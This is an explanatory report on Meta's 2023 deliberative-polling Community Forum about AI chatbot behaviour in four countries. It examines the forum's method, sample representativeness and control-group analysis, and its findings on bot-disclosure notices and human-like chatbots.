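# Meta's 2023 Community Forum on AI chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States

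## What the forum was and how it worked

The Community Forum on Generative AI was a public consultation about how AI chatbots should behave. Meta held it online on 28 and 29 October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy in applied behavioural research. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They filled in a survey, read about the subject, discussed a list of proposals in small video groups, questioned experts, and then filled in the survey again. A control group of 1,108 people only filled in the two surveys. Stanford and Meta published the results in April 2024.

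Chatbots of this kind were new to most people. They run on generative AI, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's public notice before the event, *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, described as a fairly new type of AI that picks up patterns from very large collections of data and uses them to produce new text, sound and images. ChatGPT, the best known, was less than a year old. In a July 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 5,057 American adults, only 18% had ever used it, IT World Canada reported. Meta had already begun to release such chatbots when it consulted the participants on principles for them. A month before the forum, it launched an assistant, Meta AI, for American users of WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, along with 28 chatbot characters, according to Axios' *Meta debuts new AI assistant and chatbots* (2023).

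### Why poll people after a discussion

The forum was a deliberative poll: a survey of a sample of the public before and after it reads briefing materials, discusses proposals in small groups and questions experts. James Fishkin, the political scientist who directs the Stanford lab, came up with the method in 1988. Organisers have since used it more than 150 times, by the count in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*

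Fishkin criticizes ordinary polls for measuring opinions people barely hold. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, grant that a good ordinary poll treats people as equals, since random sampling gives everyone the same chance of being selected. But the typical respondent has little information and has hardly thought about the question before the interviewer asks it. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "nonattitudes". The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab uses the term "rational ignorance" to explain that most people don't spend hours on the trade-offs in a public question because they have little reason to.

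The remedy is to keep the random sample and change what happens to the people in it. By deliberation Fishkin and Luskin mean weighing competing considerations through discussion, and they set five conditions for it:

- The discussion is informed, with reasonably accurate facts behind the arguments.
- It is balanced, so that arguments meet counter-arguments.
- It is conscientious: people talk and listen with civility.
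- It is substantive, in that people judge an argument on its merits and not by who makes it.
- It is comprehensive, giving attention to every view that a significant part of the population holds.

Participants in a deliberative poll each give their opinion in a confidential questionnaire, and the organisers compare the answers with what the same people thought beforehand (Fishkin, 2018). Participants don't need to agree, and they don't negotiate a joint statement.

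In the lab's view, the second survey is meant to show what the public would conclude if it had the chance to become better informed and more engaged. This claim is hypothetical and much more ambitious than the claim that the participants learned something. Critics have raised three objections to it. Some say that ordinary people are too ignorant and confused for deliberation to work at all. Others say that deliberation is a waste of time because people already get close to their informed preferences by following simple cues. A third group thinks it does harm because discussion favours the socially advantaged and pushes groups towards more extreme versions of their initial beliefs.

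Fishkin and Luskin answer with results from earlier polls. In Australia in 1999, during a deliberative poll on becoming a republic, the share of participants who knew a particular rule about dismissing the president rose from 16% to 73%. Across such polls, net opinion changed by a statistically significant amount (one unlikely to arise by chance alone) on well over half of the policy questions they had asked, and the participants who ended up knowing the most accounted for a disproportionate share of the change. On the third objection, about half of the small groups became more extreme and about half did not. These figures come from the method's inventors, but they are decent evidence that people learn and that learning is related to the changes in opinion. They are weaker evidence for the more ambitious claim that the second survey shows what *the public* would think. That depends on who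 turned up and on whether the briefing materials and the experts were fair, which somebody has to decide each time.

Meta said it wanted to know what people would endorse on reflection, as a government does when it consults an informed sample about policy. The second survey, taken after participants had read a briefing and heard from experts, is the better guide to that. But people will mostly use Meta's chatbots without that preparation, so the first survey may better predict their reactions.

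### Who did what

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the forum in June 2023 in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*. He contrasted it with ordinary user surveys, which collect impressions from people who may not know the subject. He also promised that Meta would publish the findings for other companies and academics to use.

Meta sponsored the forum and chose the countries. Stanford directed the design, supplied the software for the discussions and wrote the main account of the results, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). The Behavioural Insights Team wrote educational materials to give everyone the same starting knowledge, and later studied a sample of the conversations. The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants and the control group from its panels and ran the first survey.

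Sources disagree on whether this was Meta's second or third Community Forum because only some count a small 2022 pilot on climate misinformation. A much larger forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse followed that pilot.

### The weekend, step by step

Before the event, participants answered the first survey and received an information pack. The pack was 50 pages long, according to Democracy Technologies, a publication that Meta invited to observe, and covered the forum's purpose, the basics of how chatbots work and the topics for discussion. The agenda consisted of 38 proposals, each a statement about chatbot behaviour, for example that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to offer the best experience if the user is informed. Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The proposals came with background material and a list of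 pros and cons, and the organisers also showed video versions during the event.

The proposals fell under two themes, one for each day. The first, guidance and advice, covered the principles that should guide a chatbot when someone asks it for help or information. The second, interaction, covered how chatbots interact with people and how they help people interact with one another. Each day's session lasted about three hours, beginning in small groups and ending in a plenary where a panel of six AI experts answered the groups' questions.

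Participants met in 166 groups of about ten people on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video-conferencing system built for group deliberation. Each country's participants met separately and spoke their own language. The groups had no human moderator. Videos introduced the phases of the discussion, and a recorded voice announced the topic. Anyone who wanted to speak clicked a button to join a queue and had up to 45 seconds when their turn came.

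Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who designed and built the platform, describe its rules in detail in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). They were writing more than two years after the forum, so some details may be newer than October 2023. During the discussion, everyone can see a list of the pros and cons of the current proposal on the screen. If nobody talks for 20 seconds, the software prompts everyone to speak. A person who has been quiet for some time, typically three minutes, gets a private prompt, which may mention the argument that the group has discussed least. Any participant can call a vote on moving to the next proposal. The vote passes if more than half of those responding agree and at least two people do. If a group never votes to move on, the software ends the discussion after it has run over its allotted time by a fifth, except on the last item,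 which has to finish on time.

The platform moderates discussions mostly through timers, a queue and votes, though Meta and Democracy Technologies both call it "AI-moderated". AI transcribes the speech, keeps track of the arguments and flags possible abuse, and human supervisors decide what to do about serious cases. The software takes no position on the proposals and doesn't correct false statements. That leaves the briefing materials to prevent errors and the experts to correct any that come up in the groups, which Meta describes as part of the experts' job.

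The groups wrote the questions for those experts. Gelauff and colleagues describe a procedure that takes the last 15 minutes of a discussion. Each participant may submit one question. The group ranks the questions, suggests improvements, and then ranks the questions twice more to select two for the panel. The second survey came after the weekend and had the same questions about the proposals as the first.

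The schedule gave each participant 3.8 hours in the small groups, but on average people spent about two hours there, a little over half the planned time. Gelauff and colleagues put the total at 3,243 hours across 1,602 people. That number of people is higher than 1,545 because it includes everyone with a place in a group, whether or not they finished both surveys. Some of them may have left almost at once. Even with the reading and the expert panels included, "a weekend of deliberation" is a generous description.

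### What an observer saw

Democracy Technologies watched a few of the groups. One discussed a proposal that informed users should be able to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. The first speaker had no problem with it and mentioned *Her*, a film about a lonely man who falls in love with a voice assistant. The next speaker found the idea creepy but added, on reflection, that it might do less harm than prostitution. The method is meant to produce roughly this kind of exchange, in which people hear an opposing view and then develop a more nuanced one of their own.

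Many participants didn't realise they could end their turn early, so the group sat in silence until the time ran out, whereas a human moderator would have stepped in. Some kept their cameras off and contributed nothing while the observer was there, despite repeated prompts. Most people seemed enthusiastic, but some were confused about why Meta was consulting them and what would happen with the results.

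Software may still be able to do a moderator's job, despite the silences. Gelauff and colleagues cite a trial in Finland by Kimmo Grönlund and others, who randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, on ordinary video calls with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. The trial concerned a different topic in a different country, and similar shifts needn't mean equally good discussions, but it suggests that the awkwardness did not by itself spoil the forum's results. No software could have cleared up the confusion about the forum's purpose, because Meta had not said what it would do.

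### Who set the questions, and what Meta promised

Democracy Technologies reports that Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the discussion topics with the Stanford researchers. This departs from Fishkin's description of the method, in which an advisory committee with differing points of view puts the agenda together. The forum's advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. Chang and colleagues call the committee "distinguished" but name none of its members in their description of the design, so a reader of that description cannot judge how wide a range of opinion it covered.

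Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies interviewed by Democracy Technologies, thinks it matters a great deal who picks the topics, because the sponsor limits the deliberation before anyone has chosen the participants or the experts. Malkin was talking about governments, but the same limit is visible in Meta's forum. Stanford's public notice listed the displacement of workers among the risks of generative AI, yet none of the twelve questions under which Chang and colleagues group the proposals deals with jobs. Participants could say how a chatbot should behave, but none of the questions asks whether Meta should put chatbots into its apps at all. A weekend has time for only so many topics, though, and several of the questions, such as those about romance with chatbots, were uncomfortable for the company.

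The more serious objection is that Meta did not agree in advance to any specific follow-up. Clegg had written only that the principles "could then help inform our systems". Governments often promise only to consider a citizens' panel's recommendations, and some then do nothing. Voters can punish a government for that, as Democracy Technologies points out, but they have no such power over a company. Meta had accepted a firmer obligation to its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed removals of posts and users. It has pledged to carry out the board's decisions unless doing so would break the law.

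Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, called this "a fair question". Rose said that a company was a new actor in this field and that people who value deliberative democracy would understandably want to see that Meta was truly committed to using the results. Rose insisted that "the commitment is very real", while the company worked out how best to bring such input into its systems. In this reply, Rose conceded the objection more than answered it. When the results appeared, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that its teams had been reviewing the findings because they could help plan future work.

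After the next forum, in October 2024, Meta committed to publishing more about how it uses the results, and the Stanford lab planned calls to report back to past participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. In March 2026, Meta said in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the 2023 discussions had shaped its approach to chatbot memory, its notifications to users and its choice of a more neutral default style for AI agents. The account gives no dates for these changes and does not link them to named products. Meta was more specific about the metaverse forum, which it says played a direct role in adding a speech-detection tool called mute assist to its Horizon virtual worlds. Outsiders cannot tell which of the chatbot choices Meta would have made without the 2023 forum.

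## Who took part and what the control group can show

YouGov surveyed about 16,300 adults in the four countries and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. A third of them, 5,476 people, were interested. The organisers assigned 1,502 of these to the control group and invited the other 3,974 to the forum. Of those invited, 1,545 took part, far more than the 800 planned (200 in each country).

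Chang and colleagues break the numbers down by country:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Turnout among those invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
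| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Finished both control surveys | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |
| Completion rate, control group | 76.7% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 61.2% | 73.8% |

Some of these numbers differ slightly elsewhere in the same document. For example, it also lists 399 German participants and an American control group of 244. The differences are too small to matter for the results.

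Brazilians were the most interested at first (38%, against 30% in Germany) but the least likely to turn up. Across the four countries, fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov first surveyed took part.

The average participant was 39 years old in Brazil and 52 in Germany, where more than half were over 54. YouGov recruited each country's sample separately, so Chang and colleagues ask readers to treat the event as four independent deliberations. A combined result for all 1,545 participants therefore doesn't represent any real population. It would give Spain's 414 participants slightly more weight than the 393 from the United States, which has about seven times as many people. Separate samples also mean that a result found in all four countries has in effect been replicated three times. But Meta picked the countries, all of which have many Meta users, so even results shared by all four are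 weak evidence about the rest of the world.

### Volunteers from an online panel

YouGov recruits from opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys, often for a reward. The main alternative is a probability-based panel. As Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* defines it, the organiser draws addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population, and invites the people there to join. The organiser then knows each address's chance of selection, whereas nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in an opt-in panel. Fishkin and Luskin's case for deliberative polls starts from random sampling, so using an opt-in panel departs from the method.

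YouGov tries to correct for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. If women over 54 make up a fifth of a country's adults but only a tenth of the sample, each of them counts double. For the forum, YouGov used raking. It adjusted the weights so that the sample matched the population on combinations of age and gender, then on education. The second adjustment slightly disturbed the first match, so YouGov repeated both until the sample matched on everything. In the United States, it also accounted for race and region.

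The weights may have been large. Chang and colleagues put the share of Brazilian participants with no more than a primary education at 7.7% in one table and 21.7% in another, without explaining the difference. If the second figure is weighted, 26 people represented more than a fifth of Brazil's adults, and each counted as almost three participants.

Chang and colleagues write that the results are weighted and "therefore" generalizable to each country's population. They also call the participants "highly representative", and Broxmeyer writes of "representative groups of people". But in 2010 a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) concluded that no generally accepted theory justifies projecting results from opt-in panels onto a whole population. It advised against calling such samples representative, according to Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution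 over non-probability online panels*. The pollster Gary Langer was still quoting that advice at the association's conference in May 2026 (Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*).

Pew Research Center compared the accuracy of opt-in and probability-based samples in 2021. It gave the same questionnaire to almost 30,000 American adults, about half from three probability-based panels and half from three opt-in sources, and weighted all six samples in the same way. It then checked the answers against 28 reliable figures, mostly from government surveys and records, on topics such as health, work and voting. The opt-in samples were wrong by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability-based panels by 2.6. For adults under 30, the average opt-in error was about 11 points. Much of the error seemed to come from people who made little effort to answer truthfully. Among opt-in respondents,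 8% said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability-based panels.

Pew did not name the suppliers, so YouGov may not have been one of them, and it has a better reputation than most. In Undark (2024), Douglas Rivers of YouGov said the company was "competitive with anybody who's doing election polls", defending its overall record after lax quality checks had produced misleading results among young people in a poll on antisemitism. But pollsters can correct their methods against election results, and they have no true result to use for opinions about chatbots. Dutwin (2025), who runs a rival probability-based panel, grants that opt-in estimates are often close to the truth for a whole country but finds them less stable for smaller groups within it. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*,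 YouGov has also found fraudulent respondents in a 2024 British survey, though nothing connects that case to the forum.

An error of five or six points could easily reverse the result for a proposal with 51% support but would hardly matter for one with 80%.

### An unusually experienced group

A problem more specific to this forum is that its participants were much more familiar with chatbots than the general public. In the first survey, 59.5% of the American participants said they had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In Pew's survey three months earlier, 18% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT. The forum's question was broader, and more people were trying chatbots every month, but these differences hardly explain a gap of about 40 points. In the other three countries, between 62% and 64% of participants said they had used a chatbot.

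People who already use chatbots are presumably more willing to spend a weekend discussing them, and YouGov did not weight for chatbot use. How much this skews the results depends on the question. Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users mostly agreed, but in the United States users were about 20 points more in favour of human-like chatbots. If users made up 60% of the American participants and 20% of the public, that alone would raise the forum's measure of American support for human-like chatbots by about eight points.

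Chang and colleagues treat the similarity between participants' and the control group's ratings of the proposals before the forum as evidence of "attitudinal representativeness". This similarity can't support the claim about whole populations, because both groups came from the third of respondents who had expressed interest and may not resemble the other two thirds. YouGov had surveyed nearly 10,900 people who were not interested. If that survey included the proposals, comparing their ratings with the participants' would have tested the claim directly, but Chang and colleagues report no such comparison.

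Stanford was more careful in describing the next forum, held in 2024 in five other countries. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, claims representativeness only for gender and states that participants and the control group were balanced. A fair and similarly modest description of the 2023 results would be that they are the views of interested volunteers, weighted to resemble each country's adults in a few basic traits.

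Other researchers have already relied on the stronger reading. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had Americans discuss 34 of the forum's proposals with chatbots and checked whether their opinions moved in the same direction as those of the forum's 393 American participants, on the theory that deliberation is a legitimate way to change people's minds. They describe deliberative polling as starting with a random, representative sample of citizens, but the 393 participants were not such a sample. The comparison can still be useful, but these participants had an unusual amount of experience with chatbots, and many of the questions are about chatbots.

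### What the control group is for

The control group is much better suited to showing whether the forum changed the participants' opinions, which is a narrower question. People's answers can change between two surveys for other reasons. The news may affect them, and answering a question once can lead people to think about it, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, reanalysed the forum's data and found that opinions in the control group moved closer together on 43 of 44 questions, with no briefing or discussion. In Chang and colleagues' tables, 13 of the control group's 144 changes in average rating are statistically significant, compared with about seven that chance alone would produce.

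Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* says that the small groups and the separate control groups ensured that the outcomes accurately reflected the effects of deliberation. That would be true if the participants and the control groups differed only in whether they took part in the forum.

Randomly choosing whom to invite should make the invited and uninvited groups similar on average at the start, even in ways that nobody has measured. Chang and colleagues write only that respondents "were assigned" to one group or the other. Goyal and colleagues, two of whom also contributed to the Stanford report, state that assignment at these events was random, and there is no particular reason to doubt them.

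The two groups became harder to compare after assignment. Only 38.9% of the people invited took part in the forum, whereas 73.8% of the control group finished, since filling in a second questionnaire is much less work than giving up a weekend. If assignment was random, about 39% of the people assigned to the control group would also have taken part in the forum if invited. Even if all of them filled in the second survey, they would make up only about 53% of those who did. The rest, at least 47% of the final control group, would have skipped the forum or dropped out of it, and the participants by definition include nobody like that. The same calculation gives a minimum of 59% in Brazil and 34% in the United States.

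Researchers often avoid this problem by comparing everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, whether or not the invited people attended, which preserves the benefit of random assignment. That comparison isn't possible here because, among the people they invited, the organisers offered the second survey only to those who had attended.

### How similar the two groups were

Chang and colleagues' defence is that the people who remained in the two groups were alike. They found no significant differences in gender and only small ones in age. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because YouGov weighted each group separately towards the same targets for age, gender and education, which is meant to make the weighted percentages similar.

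The two groups match less closely on education. In Brazil, secondary school was the highest level of education for 42% of participants and 54% of the control group. For Spain, the table lists the share of participants with at least some university education as an impossible "5880.0%". If that means 58.8%, the column adds up to almost 110%. The other rows leave about 49%, which would be close to the control group's 46%.

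The groups' first ratings of the proposals are a better test, since YouGov did not weight for opinions. Published counts of the proposals differ. Chang and colleagues write of 38, but their tables comparing the two groups have 36 rows, and Goyal and colleagues count 44 opinion questions. Neither publication explains the difference. Participants and the control group differed significantly on three of the 36 rows in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States (on how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot, where an average rating means little). Chance alone would produce about two per country, so this is reassuring. It is less reassuring for the United States, where five gaps of half a point or more on the 11-point scale did not reach significance, so a real difference of that size could have gone unnoticed.

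Germany is the exception, with significant differences on 13 of the 36 proposals. Chang and colleagues point out that the gaps were small and that the two groups always leaned the same way. The largest gap was 1.1 points, on whether informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Still, 13 is far more than chance would normally produce, and on ten of those proposals the control group's average was closer to the middle of the scale. Weaker opinions or careless answers would have this effect. Someone who clicks through questionnaires for a reward could easily stay in the control group but would be unlikely to sit through hours of video discussion. Uneven drop-out is therefore a plausible cause, although Brazil had an even wider difference in completion rates and only three significant gaps.

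### Difference in differences

To separate the forum's effect from other changes, Chang and colleagues subtract the change in the control group from the change among participants over the same period, a method called difference in differences.

Effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

The method assumes that, without the forum, the participants' ratings would have changed by as much as the control group's did. The two groups do not need to start at the same level, because a constant gap between them cancels out in the subtraction. Nobody can observe whether the assumption is true, and the uneven drop-out makes it less certain.

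Two proposals show how much the subtraction can matter. One would let chatbots use a person's past conversations even if the user is not informed, and the other would make chatbots as human-like as possible even if the user is not informed. These are the average ratings from 0 to 10:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations, Brazil: participants | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 |
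| Past conversations, Brazil: control group | 5.75 | 5.85 | +0.09 |
| Human-like chatbots, Germany: participants | 2.76 | 2.07 | −0.69 |
| Human-like chatbots, Germany: control group | 3.53 | 3.02 | −0.50 |

(Chang and colleagues calculated the changes before rounding the averages, so a few differ by 0.01 from what the table would give.)

In Brazil, the participants' support for letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user fell sharply, by 1.06, while the control group's hardly changed, rising by 0.09. The difference in differences is −1.15, the largest in any of the four countries. The participants were already significantly less favourable than the control group in the first survey. If that gap had been due to chance, it should have shrunk by the second survey. It grew much wider instead, which is good evidence that the forum changed people's minds.

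German participants also became less supportive of human-like chatbots that don't inform the user. Their support fell by 0.69, which is highly significant on its own, but support in the control group, which didn't read or discuss anything, fell by 0.50. Subtracting the control group's change removes most of the forum's apparent effect and leaves a drop of 0.19, which is not statistically significant. That figure may slightly underestimate the effect, because the participants began closer to zero than the control group and had less room to fall.

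Subtracting the control group's change can also produce an effect when participants barely moved. Another proposal would let people use chatbots to help with their relationships without the other person knowing. German participants went from 3.16 to 3.04, a change well within the range of chance, while the control group fell from 3.88 to 3.31. The difference in differences is +0.45 and statistically significant, so by this measure the forum made Germans more tolerant of secret help from a chatbot. A simpler explanation is that the control group's first average was a little high by chance and its second was closer to the participants' level. Because this effect comes almost entirely from a change in the control group, it deserves less confidence than the Brazilian one.

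Of the 144 differences in differences, 30 are statistically significant. Even a reliable result measures only the effect of the whole forum on the people who chose to attend. The control group can't be used to separate the effect of the discussions from that of the reading, the expert panels or first-hand experience with chatbots. Between the two surveys, the share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country, so some people may have changed their minds because they had tried one for the first time.

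## Telling users that they are talking to a bot

Chang and colleagues begin their results with a question about disclosure: how often should a chatbot tell users that they are talking to a bot? Participants chose one of four answers:

- every time the chatbot responds to a question
- periodically, for example every few questions
- the first time someone registers to use a chatbot
- never, because users should assume that the responses are AI-generated

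Participants could also answer "don't know". They chose one answer rather than rating each from 0 to 10, so the percentages only show which answer people liked best. Someone who chose a notice at registration may not have objected to periodic ones.

These are the percentages before and after the forum, from Chang and colleagues:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
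| With every answer | 28.0 → 26.5 | 19.9 → 11.6 | 21.6 → 6.4 | 33.6 → 19.1 |
| Periodically | 18.5 → 21.8 | 26.6 → 35.4 | 29.4 → 43.0 | 27.2 → 36.6 |
| At registration | 37.3 → 43.2 | 47.3 → 49.4 | 39.3 → 44.9 | 30.4 → 38.7 |
| Never | 11.9 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 2.6 | 5.2 → 4.6 | 5.5 → 3.3 |
| Don't know | 4.3 → 4.5 | 2.0 → 0.9 | 4.5 → 1.1 | 3.3 → 2.3 |

(The published table rounds most of the "after" figures to whole numbers. The decimals here come from adding the published changes to the "before" figures.)

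After the discussions, a notice at registration was the most popular answer in all four countries, but it didn't win a majority in any of them. In Brazil and Germany it was at least 14 points ahead of the next answer. In Spain and the United States it was only about two points ahead of periodic notices, effectively a tie given samples of around 400 people.

Support for showing a notice with every answer fell in all four countries. The drop was 15.2 points in Spain, 14.5 in the United States and 8.3 in Germany, all highly significant, and an insignificant 1.5 in Brazil. Before the forum, this was the Americans' favourite option. Chang and colleagues write that it lost American support to the notice at registration, but in their table periodic notices gained slightly more (9.4 points) than the notice at registration (8.3). They don't explain the decline. Perhaps participants realised that a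 constant reminder would be tiresome after thinking about real conversations or trying a chatbot for the first time.

In Brazil, the main change was that the share of participants who thought notices unnecessary fell by two thirds. By the end, more than nine in ten participants in every country wanted some kind of notice. The Behavioural Insights Team also found widespread agreement on this in the conversations it studied. Participants still disagreed about how often the notice should appear.

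### One notice or several

Together, the two options with repeated notices had the support of about half the participants after discussion: 48% in Brazil, 47% in Germany, 49% in Spain and 56% in the United States. (The rounded figures for Brazil add up to 49%.) Before the forum, the totals were 47%, 47%, 51% and 61%, in the same order. Outside the United States, the discussions hardly changed how many people wanted more than one notice, and their main effect was to make people content with fewer notices.

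Registration came first partly because participants who wanted more frequent notices were split between two answers. If the only choices had been periodic notices and a single notice at registration, everyone who wanted a notice with every answer might have chosen periodic ones, and everyone who wanted none might have chosen registration. Periodic notices would then have won in the United States by 56% to 42% and lost in Germany by 47% to 52%, with Brazil and Spain almost evenly divided. Nobody asked participants for their second choice, so this is a guess. But a company that used the results to justify a single notice would be going against the wishes of about half the participants, and of most of the Americans.

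The list of options also left out a permanent label on the screen, which would keep people informed without interrupting them. "Register" is an awkward word for an assistant like Meta's, which appeared inside apps that people had already joined. Some participants may have taken the word to mean using the chatbot for the first time.

### An average that is not a rating

Chang and colleagues' tables of average ratings give the opposite impression of what people wanted. In the United States, 91% of the participants asked for some form of notice that they were talking to a bot. The tables, however, list the disclosure question among the rated proposals, as a statement that chatbots should inform users that they are interacting with a bot. The participants' averages before the forum run from 2.18 in the United States to 2.46 in Brazil, and in every country this is the lowest average in the table.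 The text also presents these numbers as ratings, comparing the American participants' 2.18 with the control group's 2.56 "on a 0 to 10 scale", on which 2.18 would mean that Americans firmly opposed telling people that they are talking to a bot.

The numbers are in fact averages of answer codes. If the four answers count as 1 to 4 in the order listed above, and "don't know" counts as 5, the American average before the forum is:

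(33.6 × 1 + 27.2 × 2 + 30.4 × 3 + 5.5 × 4 + 3.3 × 5) ÷ 100 = 2.18

The same calculation gives 2.46 for Brazil before the forum and reproduces the other six published averages. Chang and colleagues don't mention this coding, but they almost certainly used it, because all eight averages match to two decimal places.

With these codes, a lower number means more frequent notices. The difference in differences for this question is +0.19 in Spain and +0.20 in the United States, both statistically significant, so participants in these countries moved towards less frequent notices. Reading the averages as ratings would wrongly suggest that the forum made them keener on disclosure. The United States had only four significant differences in differences, including this one, and the other three measure changes in support for a proposal.

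Even with the sign reversed, the average is a poor measure. It treats the step from a notice with every answer to a periodic one as equal to the step from a single notice to none. It also places "don't know" beyond "never", as if undecided people were the most opposed to notices. In Spain, many of the undecided made up their minds, which lowered the average and hid part of the shift towards less frequent notices. The published Spanish average rose by 0.09, which is not significant, but it would have risen by 0.19 without the "don't know" answers. The Brazilian average moved by only 0.08, even though the share who wanted no notice fell by two thirds.

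The percentages for each answer are much more informative, and the tests on them are meaningful. But Chang and colleagues publish only averages for the control group, so readers can't subtract its change from, say, the 15-point fall in Spain. The control group's average went down slightly in both Spain and the United States, while the participants' went up. This suggests the control group didn't make the same shift, although a fall in "don't know" answers would also have lowered its average.

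### What "informed" could mean

The disclosure question makes clear what the chatbot would tell people, while many other proposals include only the vaguer condition "if the user is informed". Participants were far more favourable to human-like chatbots and to the use of past conversations when the proposal included that condition. In Meta's summary of the results, two of the four findings that Broxmeyer lists are qualified with "as long as people are informed". The summary leaves out the disclosure question, which was the only question about how often users should be informed.

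Hewitt and colleagues reprint the English wording of the proposals they reused, and the meaning of the condition that users be informed varies between them. In the notes on human-like design and emotional support, "informing" users means somehow reminding or notifying them that they are talking to an AI chatbot and not a human, and that the chatbot "has been designed in a particular way". The note on past conversations and online activity includes only the second point. The proposals on romance and offensive answers had no note.

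So a participant could support a chatbot that is as human-like as possible, as long as it tells users that it is a machine. The second part of the note is harder to interpret. It might mean telling people that the company made the chatbot seem human on purpose or, when it offers emotional support, that it is looking for signs of their mood.

For past conversations, the wording most naturally means that users would know the chatbot draws on what they told it before. It leaves unclear whether they would also know how long the company keeps their conversations, who can read them or what else it does with them. Knowing about a practice is also different from having a say in it. The forum had separate proposals for giving users a say, including one to let them see and delete their chat history and another to require their permission before a chatbot used their online activity. Chang and colleagues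 blur this distinction when they conclude from the answers on human-like chatbots that "user consent" was important to participants, since those proposals were only about informing people.

The condition that users be informed is least clear in the proposal to let them use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Someone who starts a romance with a chatbot usually knows that it is a machine, so a participant might have taken "informed" to mean that the user had been warned of risks such as becoming dependent on it. In all four countries, this proposal had less support than one that would let people use chatbots as they wished within the law, *regardless* of whether they were informed. The second proposal didn't mention romance, which probably explains the difference, but the informed condition evidently did little to reassure people. For offensive answers, "informed" could mean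 that users were warned about the content or only reminded that a bot wrote it.

Even the proposals that came with a note didn't specify how often users would be told any of this. "Reminding" suggests repetition, while "notifying" could mean a single message. Participants who wanted a notice with every answer and participants who wanted one at registration could both support a chatbot whose users are "informed". High support for these proposals therefore doesn't show what a company should tell its users, or when.

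### Meta's notifications and the law

The user notifications that Meta credits to the forum may be mostly about data. Meta attributes them to participants' wish for controls and for transparency about the data chatbots use, and it doesn't mention the question about telling users that they are talking to a bot. It also doesn't say whether the notifications appear once or repeatedly, which is what participants disagreed about.

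Lawmakers have since made some of these choices. The European Union's AI Act, which applies in Germany and Spain, comes closest to the registration option. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, no later than their first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The exception resembles the forum's fourth option, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says it should be read narrowly. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. California's law on companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over several conversations, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. Under LegiScan's *CA SB243*, the operator must issue a clear and conspicuous notification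 if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot is human. This general rule sets no interval for repeating the notice. New York's rule for AI companions is closer to the periodic option. According to LexBlog, the operator must notify users at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. None of these rules requires a notice with every answer.

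Regular reminders may do little to keep people from becoming dependent on chatbots, though that is one reason for requiring them. Researchers in MSUToday (2026), Michigan State University's news site, see no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachments, since people who feel connected to a chatbot already know that it isn't human. They think reminders could even encourage dependence. Their objection applies less to a notice meant only to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person, and a single notice may be enough for that.

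## Human-like chatbots, emotional support and romance

A chatbot can remind people that it is a machine and still joke, sympathise or flirt as a person would. Eleven of the forum's questions were about how far chatbots should act like people in these ways and whether they should help users with their relationships with other people.

Chang and colleagues explain "human-like" as appearing as human as possible in writing and in interactions with users. This manner doesn't require deception, since a chatbot labeled as a bot can still write like a person. Emotional support is something a chatbot does for a person, and companionship is a relationship that lasts beyond one conversation. A chatbot with a mechanical style could in principle offer either, and a very human-like one might be used only for a task such as selling train tickets.

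The definition doesn't cover whether a chatbot should have a name, a face or a life story, or whether it may claim to have feelings, so participants who wanted "human-like" chatbots may have wanted quite different things.

### Three questions about seeming human

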